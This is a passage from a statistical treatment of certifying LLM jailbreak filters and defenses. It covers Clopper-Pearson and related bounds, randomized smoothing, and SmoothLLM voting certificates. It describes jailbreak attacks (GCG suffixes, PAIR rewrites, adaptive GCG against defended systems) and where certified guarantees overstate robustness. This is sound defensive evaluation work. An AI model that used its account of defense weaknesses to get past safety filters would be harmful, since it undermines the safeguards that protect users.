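The DistilBERT filter flagged 120 of 120 prompts, so the lower bound on its flagging rate for prompts from the same source is $0.05^{1/120}=97.5\%$ at 95% confidence and $0.001^{1/120}=94.4\%$ at 99.9% confidence. A guarantee for other prompts from that source should therefore claim at most 97.5%, not the published 100%.

The error bars in the original paper would not have revealed this gap. Kumar and colleagues compute the standard error of an accuracy of $a$ percent on $N$ prompts as

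$$\sqrt{\frac{a(100-a)}{N-1}}.$$

The standard error is 1.2 percentage points for a measured rate of 92% on 520 prompts, but it is zero for a rate of 100% on any number of prompts. This is because the formula estimates the spread of the scores from the sample, and the scores are all the same when there are no misses.

A logarithm turns the zero-miss bound into a rule for mental arithmetic. Since $\delta^{1/n}=e^{-\ln(1/\delta)/n}$, and $e^{-x}$ is never less than $1-x$,

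$$L\;\ge\;1-\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

For $\delta=0.05$ the logarithm is 2.996, so after $n$ clean passes the miss rate is at most $3/n$ with 95% confidence (the *rule of three*). The 3 becomes 4.6 for 99% confidence and 6.9 for 99.9%. The table compares perfect scores with samples in which the filter misses about 8%, as the Llama 2 filter does.

| Prompts | No misses, 95% confidence | No misses, 99% | No misses, 99.9% | 8% missed, 95% confidence |
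|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 94.2% | 91.2% | 87.1% | 82.6% |
| 100 | 97.0% | 95.5% | 93.3% | 86.0% |
| 300 | 99.0% | 98.5% | 97.7% | 88.9% |
| 520 | 99.4% | 99.1% | 98.7% | 89.7% |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 99.5% | 99.3% | 90.4% |

All of these figures assume independent prompts. If the 120 test prompts were really 30 clusters of near-copies, the perfect score would give a lower bound of only $0.05^{1/30}=90.5\%$.

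### The exact bound when there are misses

The last column of the table uses the *Clopper-Pearson* bound, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. It applies the same reasoning to any score. The bound is the clean rate at which a filter would do as well as the observed score, or better, with probability exactly $\delta$:

$$\sum_{k=X}^{n}\binom{n}{k}L^k(1-L)^{n-k}=\delta.$$

If $X=n$, only one term is left and the equation becomes $L^n=\delta$. Otherwise, the solution is the $\delta$ quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters $X$ and $n-X+1$, which spreadsheets and statistical software can calculate. In the Python library SciPy, `binomtest` gives the one-sided bound if the user sets `alternative` to `greater`. The default is two-sided.

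The Llama 2 filter's 92% is an average over repeated calls, but it corresponds to about 478 flags in 520 single calls. For that count, the exact lower bound is 89.7% at 95% confidence and 87.6% at 99.9% confidence. If removing near-duplicates from AdvBench left 207 prompts and the filter missed 17 of them, the 95% bound would be about 88%.

This bound overstates $p$ with probability below $\delta$ for every possible $p$. Let $x$ be the smallest count whose bound $L$ is above $p$. By definition, a filter with clean rate $L$ reaches a count of $x$ or more with probability $\delta$. The bound is too high only when the real filter's count is at least $x$, and this happens with probability below $\delta$ because the real filter has the lower rate $p$.

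The bound is usually lower than this guarantee requires. The count $X$ is a whole number, so the probability of an error can rarely equal 5% exactly. For example, if a filter has a true rate of 97% and is tested on 120 prompts, a perfect score gives a bound of 97.5%, which is too high, but a single miss gives a bound below 97%. The certificate is therefore false only after a perfect score, which happens 2.6% of the time.

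Statisticians disagree about whether this is worthwhile. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, call the two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval "wastefully conservative". They advise against it unless the user insists that coverage (the share of repeated samples in which an interval contains the true value) never fall below the stated level. A certificate does require this, so their objection does not apply to it. They also point out that other exact intervals are shorter, but that advantage exists only for two-sided intervals.

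Clopper-Pearson gives the highest valid one-sided lower bound among rules that never lower the bound when the filter flags more prompts. Suppose such a rule gave a higher bound than Clopper-Pearson for some count $x$, and a filter's true rate lay between the two bounds. The filter would flag $x$ or more prompts with probability above $\delta$, and whenever it did, the rule would overstate its rate.

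The exact bound is also only slightly looser than good approximate bounds at these sample sizes. Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, compared the exact one-sided bound with three good approximate ones and found that it lies further from the true rate by about $1/(2n)$ on average, which is 0.1 percentage points for 520 prompts and 0.4 for 120. Thulin also notes that some regulators require exact intervals.

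### The normal and Wilson approximations

The interval in most introductory textbooks treats the observed rate as if it followed a normal distribution, the bell curve. Its one-sided lower bound is

$$L=\hat p-z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}},$$

where $z$ is 1.645 for 95% confidence. (The two-sided interval uses 1.96.) For 478 of 520, this gives 90.0%, only 0.3 points above the exact bound. For 120 of 120, it gives 100%.

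Between these two cases, the formula can fail without visible warning. For the earlier filter with a true rate of 97%, tested on 120 prompts, the normal bound is too high after a perfect score and also after one miss, when it is 97.8%. These two outcomes have a combined probability of 12.2%, more than twice the stated 5%.

A larger sample does not reliably fix the problem. Brown and colleagues calculated the coverage of the two-sided 95% normal interval for a rate of 0.5%, which is equivalent to a clean rate of 99.5% with flags and misses exchanged. Coverage climbs to 94.5% at 591 trials and drops to 79.2% at 592. With one miss, the interval just reaches down to 99.5% at 591 prompts but stops just above it at 592. From that point on, every test with no misses or one miss gives a lower bound above the true rate, and about a fifth of tests end that way. They also found that the usual textbook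 conditions for using the formula, such as expecting at least five misses, do not guarantee adequate coverage.

Edwin Wilson proposed a better approximation in 1927. The normal formula estimates the sampling error from the observed rate, which is why the error vanishes at 100%. Wilson's method uses the sampling error that the hypothetical rate $L$ would produce:

$$\hat p-L=z\sqrt{\frac{L(1-L)}{n}}.$$

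Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in $L$, whose lower solution is

$$L=\frac{X+z^2/2-z\sqrt{n\hat p(1-\hat p)+z^2/4}}{n+z^2}.$$

For 478 of 520, the two-sided Wilson interval is 89.3% to 94.0%, and the one-sided lower bound is 89.7%, which matches the exact bound after rounding. For a perfect score, the one-sided formula reduces to $n/(n+z^2)$, which is 97.8% for 120 prompts. This is slightly too high, because a filter with a true rate of 97.7% gets a perfect score 6.1% of the time, and the Wilson bound then exceeds the true rate more often than the 5% that a 95% bound allows.

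The Wilson interval is well regarded because its coverage, averaged over all possible rates, is very close to the stated level. Brown and colleagues recommend it for small samples. But at rates very close to 0 or 1, its coverage can fall as low as 83.8% in large samples. This error is harmless in a test of a nearly perfect filter, because it occurs when the filter misses a prompt and the *upper* limit is below the true rate, so the interval understates the filter's rate.

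A method with accurate two-sided coverage can still give a poor one-sided bound, because errors at the two ends of the interval can cancel out, as Liu and Kott explain in *Evaluating Alternative One-Sided Coverage Intervals for a Proportion*. They compared ten one-sided methods for samples of 30. At high rates, the Wilson lower bound tended to err on the safe side, covering the true rate more than 95% of the time. Two methods designed for one-sided use, by Cai and by Kott and Liu, had coverage close to 95% at almost all rates, but it fell to 88% and 90.1% respectively at the worst rates. Only Clopper-Pearson's coverage never fell below 95%. Thulin excludes the one-sided normal and Wilson bounds from a separate comparison of methods, citing their very poor performance.

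### Simulated evaluations

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova tested these methods under conditions like those of a language-model benchmark. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal formula.) They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1. For each accuracy, they simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 tests in all. They then computed intervals at 100 confidence levels from 80% to 99.5% and counted how often each method's intervals contained the true accuracy. Repeating the experiment with five random seeds changed these rates by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

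With 100 questions, the nominal 95% normal intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, so their error rate was 1.5 times the nominal 5%. Bootstrap intervals also contained it less often than they should have. Wilson and Bayesian intervals were close to the stated level at every sample size, and Clopper-Pearson intervals were wider than necessary. On a real benchmark of 20 tool-use tasks, some normal intervals extended beyond 100%, and others had zero width because the model got every task right or every task wrong.

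The 92.5% figure overstates how well the normal formula works for a filter with a high clean rate. It averages over accuracies from 0 to 1, including the middle of the range, where the formula works best, and it counts errors at both ends.

Clopper-Pearson is the right default for a certificate because, unlike the other methods here, it meets the traditional definition of a confidence interval, which requires at least the nominal coverage at every value of the parameter (Agresti and Min, 2001, *On Small-Sample Confidence Intervals for Parameters in Discrete Distributions*). A certificate concerns one filter with one fixed clean rate, so if a method's coverage is too low at that rate, higher coverage at other rates does not make up for it. Bowyer and colleagues advise against Clopper-Pearson as too conservative and recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals, which is reasonable for someone who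 reports many benchmark scores and wants error bars that are right on average.

The lower bound's guarantee no longer holds if the prompts are not independent. To simulate clustered questions, Bowyer and colleagues drew each cluster's accuracy from a Beta distribution with parameters $d\theta$ and $d(1-\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the overall accuracy and $d$ controls how much the clusters differ. The correlation between two answers in the same cluster is $\rho=1/(d+1)$, so $d=1$ gives $\rho=0.5$. Normal intervals had the wrong coverage for small tests even with clustered standard errors, and the Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals also failed.

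Only the Bayesian analysis that included the clusters worked. It draws 10,000 pairs of $\theta$ and $d$ from their assumed distributions and weights each pair by the probability of the observed results given that pair. It then resamples the values of $\theta$ in proportion to those weights and takes percentiles of the resampled values.

The method did well partly because the same model generated and analyzed the data. It still did well when Bowyer and colleagues varied the distribution of $\theta$ as a check, but they kept the assumed distribution of $d$, and real clusters may differ in some other way. Keeping one prompt per cluster and using the exact bound avoids having to assume how clusters differ.

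### What the confidence level leaves out, and what a prior adds

Raising the confidence level lowers the certified lower bound without making the filter catch more prompts. The confidence level accounts only for random sampling error, not for errors such as mislabeled prompts or a sample from the wrong population.

Fewer than 95% of published certificates may be true, even if each is issued at 95% confidence. Suppose 1,000 filters are each tested on their own 120 prompts, and 900 have a true clean rate of 97% while 100 have a rate of 99.9%. On average, 23 of the weaker filters and 89 of the stronger ones get a perfect score and a certificate that their clean rate is at least 97.5%. About 21% of those certificates are false, although each test had less than a 5% chance of producing a false one. The share depends on how many weak filters people submit for testing, which can't be learned from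 a single test.

Bayesian methods supply the missing ingredient as an assumption. The analyst chooses a *prior*, a distribution that describes which clean rates are plausible before the test. With a Beta prior, the updated distribution, called the *posterior*, has a simple form:

$$p\sim\text{Beta}(a,b)\quad\text{before the test},\qquad p\sim\text{Beta}(X+a,\;n-X+b)\quad\text{after it}.$$

The prior acts like $a$ extra flagged prompts and $b$ extra missed ones. The $\delta$ quantile of the posterior is a lower bound that $p$ exceeds with probability $1-\delta$, given the prior. Many people mistakenly interpret an ordinary confidence bound as this kind of probability statement about $p$.

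A common choice is the *uniform* prior, $a=b=1$, which treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Its lower bound is almost the same as the exact Clopper-Pearson bound. Thulin's formula shows that removing one flagged prompt from the sample and then applying the uniform prior gives the Clopper-Pearson lower bound for the full sample. For a perfect score, the uniform prior has the same effect as one more clean pass, so the bound is $\delta^{1/(n+1)}$. The *Jeffreys* prior, also popular, has $a=b=1/2$ and puts more weight near 0 and 1.

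| Method | 95% lower bound for 478 of 520 | 95% lower bound for 120 of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 90.0% | 100% |
| Wilson | 89.7% | 97.8% |
| Clopper-Pearson (exact) | 89.7% | 97.5% |
| Beta posterior, uniform prior | 89.7% | 97.6% |
| Beta posterior, Jeffreys prior | 89.8% | 98.4% |

The choice of method hardly matters with 42 misses, but with none the bounds differ by up to 2.5 points, and the Jeffreys bound is too high to use in a certificate. A filter with a true rate of 98% gets a perfect score 8.9% of the time, and its Jeffreys bound would then be 98.4%. Brown and colleagues recommend either the Wilson or the Jeffreys interval for samples of 40 or fewer. They also describe a modified Jeffreys interval that uses the exact limit at a perfect score, because the original limit is too high there.

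A stronger prior can raise the bound without any new test. A developer who believed the filter was excellent might choose $a=99$ and $b=1$, which amounts to adding 98 imaginary successes to the uniform prior. The bound for 120 of 120 would rise from 97.6% to 98.6%. This would be a sensible way to combine evidence if the 98 successes were real results from an earlier test of the same filter on the same population. But a customer or regulator would have no reason to accept the higher bound if the successes reflected only the developer's opinion.

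Bayesian bounds can also be too cautious. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated models that were all fairly accurate but kept the uniform prior, the Bayesian intervals were too wide on small tests, and the problem faded as the tests grew. The exact bound should be a certificate's headline figure, and a Bayesian bound can accompany it if the report states the prior.

### How many prompts to test

The number of prompts should follow from the claim that the certificate is meant to support. With no misses, the bound reaches a target rate $t$ when $t^n\le\delta$, so the test needs

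$$n\ge\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln t}$$

prompts. The table gives the smallest sufficient number at 95% confidence, and the larger numbers needed if the plan tolerates one or two misses.

| Clean rate to certify | No misses allowed | One miss allowed | Two misses allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

AdvBench is too small to certify a clean rate of 99.9% for a wider population at this confidence level. Doing so would take nearly six times as many prompts as it contains, even with no misses or duplicates.

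The smallest test is rarely the best choice, because a good filter can easily fail it. A filter with a true rate of 98% should qualify for a 95% certificate, but it has only a 30% chance of flagging all 59 prompts. In a test of 520 prompts, the exact bound stays above 95% with up to 17 misses, so the same filter would pass about 98% of the time.

The evaluator has to fix the number of prompts before the test begins. Suppose the evaluator plans to test 59 prompts and to continue to 93 if there is exactly one miss. Both numbers are in the table, and each test is valid on its own. But a filter with a true rate of exactly 95% has a 4.8% chance of passing at 59 and a further 2.6% chance of passing at 93 after one miss in the first 59. The combined plan therefore has an error rate of about 7.5%.

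Stopping at a convenient moment has a similar effect, because the bound rises slightly with each clean pass and drops sharply at each miss. After 120 clean passes, one miss on the next prompt would lower the bound from 97.5% to 96.1%. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, show such jumps in Clopper-Pearson intervals for the chance that a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. They use the two-sided formula, with $\delta/2$ in place of $\delta$, because they want both a lower and an upper limit. Using that formula in a certificate would give the DistilBERT filter a bound of 97.0% instead of 97.5%.

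When the filter misses a noticeable share of prompts, precision costs much more. Thulin's expansion of the exact bound, rewritten for a clean rate, puts the average gap between the true rate and the bound at about

$$p-L\approx z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}+\frac{(2p-1)z^2+1+p}{3n}.$$

In large samples the square-root term dominates. It comes from the variance of an average, which is $p(1-p)/n$. The typical error is the square root of this variance, so it shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, and halving it takes four times as many prompts. For a filter with a clean rate of 92%, it takes about 630 prompts to get a 95% lower bound two percentage points below the true rate, and about 2,260 to get one that is one point below. The increase is slightly less than fourfold because the second term shrinks faster than the square-root term.

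At a perfect score, the gap between the measured rate and the lower bound is about $3/n$, so doubling the number of prompts halves it. Extra prompts therefore help a nearly perfect filter more than a mediocre one. For a filter that misses nothing, going from 520 prompts to 1,000 cuts the gap from 0.6 points to 0.3. For a filter that misses 8%, it raises the bound from 89.7% to 90.4%, and no number of prompts could raise it above 92%.

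## Accounting for randomness inside the defense

The exact bound counts each prompt as one hit or one miss. But some filters, such as the one built on Llama 2, may flag a prompt on one call and pass it on the next. This *internal randomness* adds to the error from testing only a sample of prompts. Repeating the calls on each prompt reduces the error from internal randomness but not the error from sampling.

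### Two sources of error

Let $p_i$ be the probability that the filter flags prompt $i$ on a single call. The clean rate $p$ is the average of $p_i$ over the target population. Suppose an evaluator draws $n$ independent prompts, calls the filter $r$ times on each, and averages all the verdicts. The variance of that average is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p)=\frac{B}{n}+\frac{W}{nr}.$$

Here $B$ is the variance of $p_i$ across prompts, and $W$ is the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$, the variance of a single verdict on a fixed prompt. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the two terms data noise and prediction noise. More prompts shrink both terms, but more repeats shrink only $W/(nr)$.

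$B+W$ equals $p(1-p)$, so the clean rate determines the sum but not how it is divided between $B$ and $W$. One filter with a clean rate of 92% might flag each harmful prompt 92% of the time, which makes $B$ zero. Another might always flag 92% of the prompts and never flag the rest, which makes $W$ zero. The table shows the standard error for these two filters, and for one in between, on 520 prompts.

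| Filter with a 92% clean rate | 1 call per prompt | 4 calls | 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags every prompt 92% of the time | 1.19 points | 0.59 | 0.12 |
| Half the variance between prompts, half within | 1.19 points | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Always flags 92% of prompts, never the rest | 1.19 points | 1.19 | 1.19 |

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* works through a case in which $p_i$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Two calls per prompt cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of calls can cut it by more than two thirds.

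The same paper warns against pooling repeated answers as if they were independent. In the table's last column, the evaluator has 52,000 verdicts. The usual formula for independent trials gives a standard error of 0.12 points, which is correct for the first filter but only a tenth of the correct value for the last.

If labeled prompts are plentiful, it is better to use each extra call on a new prompt than on a repeat. The exact Clopper-Pearson bound also works best with one call per prompt, because each verdict is then an independent trial that produces a flag with probability $p$, however the variance splits. The bound therefore applies unchanged and covers both sources of error. An evaluator who already has repeated calls can keep one per prompt, chosen at random.

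Repeats are the right tool when the certificate concerns a fixed list of prompts. The term $B/n$ then drops out, and the evaluator can make the remaining error as small as necessary by running every prompt enough times. Wang's example of such a list is a driving test with published questions.

Wang measured both kinds of noise for more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that prediction noise was usually larger. This finding concerns the difference between two models' scores on the same questions. Much of the data noise cancels in that difference because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. The data noise in a single filter's clean rate doesn't cancel this way, so the finding is not a reason to favor repeats when measuring that rate.

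Lowering the model's *temperature*, the setting that controls how much its replies vary, can remove the internal randomness, but *Adding Error Bars to Evals* advises against doing this just to get a steadier score. At temperature zero, a true-or-false answer that had a 60% chance of being correct becomes always correct, and one that had a 40% chance becomes always wrong. If $p_i$ was spread evenly between 0 and 1, the variance between prompts triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The average can change too. If $p_i$ was spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, the average rises from 2/3 to 3/4. A company may still run its filter at temperature zero, but it then has to measure the clean rate at that temperature.

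A better way to remove the noise is to read the model's probabilities directly. A language model computes the probability of each possible next token before it picks one. When a verdict depends on a single token, the evaluator can record $p_i$ from one call, which has the same effect as repeating the call an unlimited number of times.

### What 60,000 draws established

Kumar and colleagues explain in a footnote that they accounted for Llama 2's randomness by drawing 60,000 prompts at random, with replacement, from the 520 and running the filter once on each draw. They state that the resulting 92% has an error of less than one percentage point with 99.9% confidence.

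The statement is correct for the average over those 520 prompts. Each draw is an independent trial that produces a flag with probability equal to that average. Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any independent scores between 0 and 1, limits the error of an average of $n$ scores to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

except with probability $\delta$. For 60,000 draws and $\delta=0.001$, this is 0.8 points. The normal approximation gives 0.4.

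For a claim about a wider population of harmful requests, the relevant $n$ is the number of different prompts. The table shows the 99.9% margin of error in each direction for both claims.

| Claim | Independent units | Normal approximation | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the 520 AdvBench prompts | 60,000 draws | 0.4 points | 0.8 points |
| Clean rate in a wider population | 520 prompts | 3.9 points | 8.5 points |

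The 3.9 points are calculated as if all the variance lay between prompts. If some of it lies within prompts, averaging over the 60,000 draws has removed most of that part, and the error is smaller. The split cannot be calculated from the published average. Hoeffding's margin is wider because it allows for as much variance as scores averaging 50% could have, and scores averaging 92% cannot vary that much. For single calls, the exact 99.9% bound is 87.6%, which is 4.4 points below the observed rate.

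All these margins assume that the 520 AdvBench prompts are an independent sample, which they are not. With only the 207 prompts left after deduplication, the normal margin would be 6.2 points.

Random draws were also not the most efficient way to measure the dataset's average, because they select some prompts more often than others by chance, which adds error. Calling the filter exactly 115 times on each prompt would have avoided this error and taken 59,800 calls.

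Kumar and colleagues' theorem holds for each prompt, so they can certify the average rate directly, without bounding each prompt separately. The guarantee may still vary widely between prompts. If the filter flags most prompts every time but others only half the time, the guarantee for those others is only one half.

### Randomized smoothing and one bound per input

Other certified defenses do make a separate statement about each input. The best-known is *randomized smoothing*, which adds random noise to an input many times and returns the most common verdict. Mathias Lecuyer and colleagues first used it as a provable defense for image classifiers. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, then proved the strongest guarantee the method allows.

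Their version adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel. Suppose the underlying classifier gives the most common answer on at least a share $p_A$ of the noisy copies, with $p_A$ above one half. The smoothed classifier then gives the same answer for every image within a distance

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. With $p_A=99\%$, for example, the radius is $2.33\sigma$.

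The proof uses the classifier that is easiest to fool among all those with the same $p_A$. This classifier divides the images along a flat boundary at right angles to the attack. Moving the image a distance $R$ toward that boundary lowers the share from $p_A$ to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-R/\sigma)$, which reaches one half exactly at the stated radius. For any other classifier with that $p_A$, the image must move at least as far before the share falls to one half.

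Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies of the image to guess the most common answer, then 100,000 fresh copies to count how often it occurs. The count gives a one-sided Clopper-Pearson lower bound with $\delta=0.001$. If the bound exceeds one half, they substitute it for $p_A$ in the formula and certify the resulting radius. Otherwise they issue no certificate. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the bound is 99.993% and the certified radius is $3.8\sigma$, although the true radius might be unlimited.

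As with erase-and-check, the measurement needs no attack, because all the noisy copies come from the clean image. But here the failure probability refers to the random noise added to one image, not to the choice of images.

To summarize a classifier, Cohen and colleagues report the share of test images that it classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least some chosen size. This share is slightly unreliable, because each certificate may be false with probability up to $\delta$. An appendix shows how to correct for this. If $Y$ of $m$ test images receive a certificate, the true share of robust images is at least

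$$\frac{1}{1-\delta}\left(\frac{Y}{m}-\delta-\sqrt{\frac{2\delta(1-\delta)\ln(1/\delta')}{m}}-\frac{\ln(1/\delta')}{3m}\right)$$

except with probability $\delta'$. The argument counts false certificates. An image that is not robust receives one with probability at most $\delta$, so on average the false certificates make up at most a share $\delta$ of the test set. The last two terms allow for an unlucky run in which there are more.

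On 500 images, with both failure probabilities at 0.001, the correction lowers a certified accuracy of 49% to 48.0%. Cohen and colleagues call the difference negligible and leave the correction out of their main results, which is reasonable for their purpose. But the corrected figure still describes only those 500 images, and a claim about all similar images needs a further allowance for the choice of images.

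### Fifty prompts with a million samples each

*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) applied smoothing to detectors of harmful prompts. The noise has to suit text, so one version replaces each token with a blank mask with probability $\beta$, and another replaces it with a random token. The smoothed detector scores a prompt by averaging the verdicts on its noisy copies, and flags the prompt if the score is above a threshold $\tau$.

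The guarantee is easy to derive for masking. Suppose an attacker substitutes $d$ tokens. In a share $\beta^d$ of the copies, the noise masks all $d$ of those positions, and the attacked prompt then looks exactly like the clean one. At worst, the attack turns every other copy from a flag into a pass, so

$$\text{attacked score}\;\ge\;\text{clean score}-(1-\beta^d).$$

With $\beta=0.1$ and two substitutions, $\beta^d$ is 0.01, so the formula guarantees nothing unless the clean score exceeds 0.99, and the guaranteed score can never exceed 0.01. The threshold therefore has to be tiny. Chen and colleagues set it at 0.000046, and when they raised it to 0.1 in six sample configurations, the average certified radius fell to zero.

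The experiment used 50 prompts from AdvBench, a million noisy copies of each, and a one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound with $\delta=0.01$ for every prompt. With GPT-4o as the detector and random token replacement as the noise, the certificates covered an average of 2.02 substituted tokens per prompt.

The very low threshold makes these certificates hard to use. They describe the exact smoothed score, which a working service can only estimate. If an attack pushed the score down to the threshold and each copy of the prompt gave a yes-or-no verdict, the service would need about 65,000 copies to have a 95% chance of getting at least one flag.

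Chen and colleagues state that their guarantee is per input, with no correction for testing 50 prompts at once. For any one prompt chosen before the test, the probability that the bound is too high is at most 1%. But the probability that at least one of the 50 bounds is too high may be as much as $1-0.99^{50}$, or 39%. A reader who relies on the whole list, or who picks out the prompt with the highest bound after the test, therefore no longer has 99% confidence in the result.

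Dividing the failure probability by 50 and computing each bound with $\delta=0.0002$ makes all 50 bounds hold together with 99% confidence, because the chances of error then add up to at most 1%. With a million copies per prompt, this lowers the bound by less than 0.01 percentage points for a prompt that the detector flags on 99.5% of its copies. Chen and colleagues could have offered the stronger statement with almost no change to their bounds, although a prompt that only just qualifies for a given number of substitutions might then qualify for one fewer.

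A claim about other harmful prompts is much weaker. Suppose 40 of the 50 prompts received certificates for two substitutions. Cohen and colleagues' formula, with both failure probabilities at 0.01, shows that at least 37 of the 50 are truly robust. For the population from which the prompts came, the evaluator first computes the exact 99% bound for 40 successes in 50, which is $L=63.7\%$. This is a bound on how often a prompt *receives* a certificate. Since a prompt that is not robust receives one with probability at most $\delta$, the share of robust prompts is at least

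$$\frac{L-\delta}{1-\delta}=\frac{0.637-0.01}{0.99}=63.3\%.$$

Even if all 50 prompts had qualified, the population bound would be only 91%. The experiment used 50 million noisy copies, but using a hundred times as many would barely change these two figures, because they depend on the number of prompts.

### A measured rate inside a voting formula

Some certificates use a formula to calculate the final number from the measured rate. One example is the certificate for SmoothLLM, a defense that Alexander Robey and colleagues published in 2023. SmoothLLM makes $N$ copies of a prompt and randomly changes a set percentage of the characters in each. It submits the copies to the chat model, checks which responses are jailbroken, and returns a response that agrees with the majority. The idea is that changing a few characters will make most adversarial suffixes fail.

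The original certificate assumes that an attack always fails once at least $k$ characters of its suffix have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this assumption on Llama 2 and Vicuna. The attack success rate fell quickly as they changed more characters, but then leveled off above zero. They therefore propose a weaker assumption. A suffix is *$(k,\varepsilon)$-unstable* if, after at least $k$ of its characters have changed, it jailbreaks the model with probability at most $\varepsilon$.

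Let $s$ be the probability that a single altered copy fails to jailbreak the model, and let $X$ be the number of changes that land in the suffix. The certificate is then

$$\Pr[\text{blocked}]=\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}s^t(1-s)^{N-t},\qquad s\ge(1-\varepsilon)\Pr[X\ge k].$$

In one example, the prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the suffix, and each copy has 24 characters changed. The probability that at least 8 of the changes land in the suffix is 86%. With $k=8$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, $s$ is at least 82%, and a vote over ten copies blocks the attack with probability 99.6%.

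Everything now depends on $\varepsilon$. Kumarappan and Mehrotra took 500 harmful prompts, ran attacks on them, and fitted a curve to the success rate after $i$ changed characters. For one kind of alteration on Llama 2, the curve is

$$0.165\,e^{-0.112i}+0.0427.$$

At ten characters it gives 9.7%, which they round up to $\varepsilon=0.10$.

The rounding leaves a margin of 0.3 points, which is too small to cover sampling error. If the rate at ten characters came from 500 independent trials, its upper 95% confidence bound would be about 12%. The certificate should use that bound and include its 5% failure probability. Using the bound has little effect on the vote. Assuming for simplicity that every copy has at least ten changed suffix characters, a vote over ten copies fails 0.015% of the time if $\varepsilon$ is 10%, and 0.04% if it is 12%.

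A much larger problem is that we can infer little about individual attacks from an average over attacks. The table shows four ways attacks could average a 10% success rate per copy.

| How the attacks differ | Share blocked by a ten-copy vote |
|---|---|
| Every attack succeeds on 10% of copies | 99.985% |
| One attack in five succeeds on half its copies, the rest never | 92.5% |
| One attack in ten succeeds on every copy, the rest never | 90% |
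| Two attacks in fifteen succeed on 75% of copies, the rest never | 87.7% |

Voting helps when failures are scattered at random over the copies, but not when an attack succeeds on every copy, because then every vote is wrong. In the last case, voting does slightly worse than a single altered copy, which would block 90%. No other mix of attacks with this average gives a noticeably worse result for the defense, so an average attack success rate of 10% by itself supports a guarantee of about 87.7%, not 99.985%.

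Applying the voting formula to an average gives a different answer from averaging the formula's results, because the formula is a steep curve. Erase-and-check does not have this problem, because its certified number is the average clean rate itself.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra's definition applies to one suffix at a time, as the formula requires. But the fitted curve gives the average success rate over all 500 prompts. A valid certificate for each attack would need evidence that no attack, or only a known share of them, exceeds $\varepsilon$.

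The curve suggests that the attacks differ a lot. Extended back to zero changes, it gives a success rate of 20.8%. An unaltered attack usually either works every time or never works, so this suggests that about one attack in five worked on Llama 2 before any changes. If only those attacks could still succeed after ten changes, their success rate would be 9.7/20.8, or about 47% per copy, and a ten-copy vote would block only about 70% of them. This estimate is rough because the curve may fit poorly near zero, but it is far below 99.985%.

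To help determine whether success is spread evenly across attacks or concentrated in a few, the evaluator could make two altered copies of each attack and record how often both succeed. Both copies will succeed for 1% of attacks if every attack has a 10% success rate, but for 10% if one attack in ten always succeeds and the rest never do. With more copies per attack, the evaluator could estimate each attack's success rate and report the share of attacks with rates below $\varepsilon$.

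Even then, the certificate would cover only attacks like those in the test. Kumarappan and Mehrotra acknowledge that their fitted numbers apply to one combination of model and attack, and that anyone using the method should refit them. They found that PAIR, which rewrites the request in persuasive language, survives character changes better than GCG, which adds a nonsense suffix. They also assume that the attacker cannot adapt the suffix to the altered copies.

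Chen and colleagues built a stronger version of GCG that optimizes against the whole defended system. It reduced nearly all the deterministic defenses they tested to 0% robustness, but SmoothLLM still appeared to be 62% to 68% robust. They regard that result as a loose upper limit on SmoothLLM's robustness, since randomness can make attacks harder to find without removing them. For the same reason, an $\varepsilon$ measured with existing attacks on a random defense may be too low.

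### Bounds for a single fixed prompt

For a claim about one fixed prompt, the only randomness is inside the defense, because no prompts are sampled. Nazeri and colleagues computed Clopper-Pearson intervals for the chance of a harmful response to such a prompt, and the lower limit was zero whenever no sampled response was harmful.

The new method finds a better lower limit on the probability of a harmful response by searching the tree of possible responses. Each branch adds a token, and the probability of a partial response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Once a partial response is harmful, the method counts every continuation as harmful and adds the probability of that branch to a running total. The search favors branches whose internal representations resemble those of known harmful responses. Searching the wrong branches wastes effort but doesn't invalidate the bound,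 which holds with certainty because the total can never exceed the true probability.

One experiment tested Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, with a request for dangerous ingredients. The model sampled from the ten most likely tokens at each step, at a temperature of 1.0. Ordinary sampling, limited to 1,000 generated tokens, found no harmful response and gave a 95% interval of 0 to 5.2% for the probability of one. With the same limit, the tree search proved that this probability was at least $4.25\times10^{-7}$, or about one in 2.4 million. At a temperature of 0.2, the proven lower bound was only about $4\times10^{-19}$, which is another reason to state the temperature along with any certified rate.

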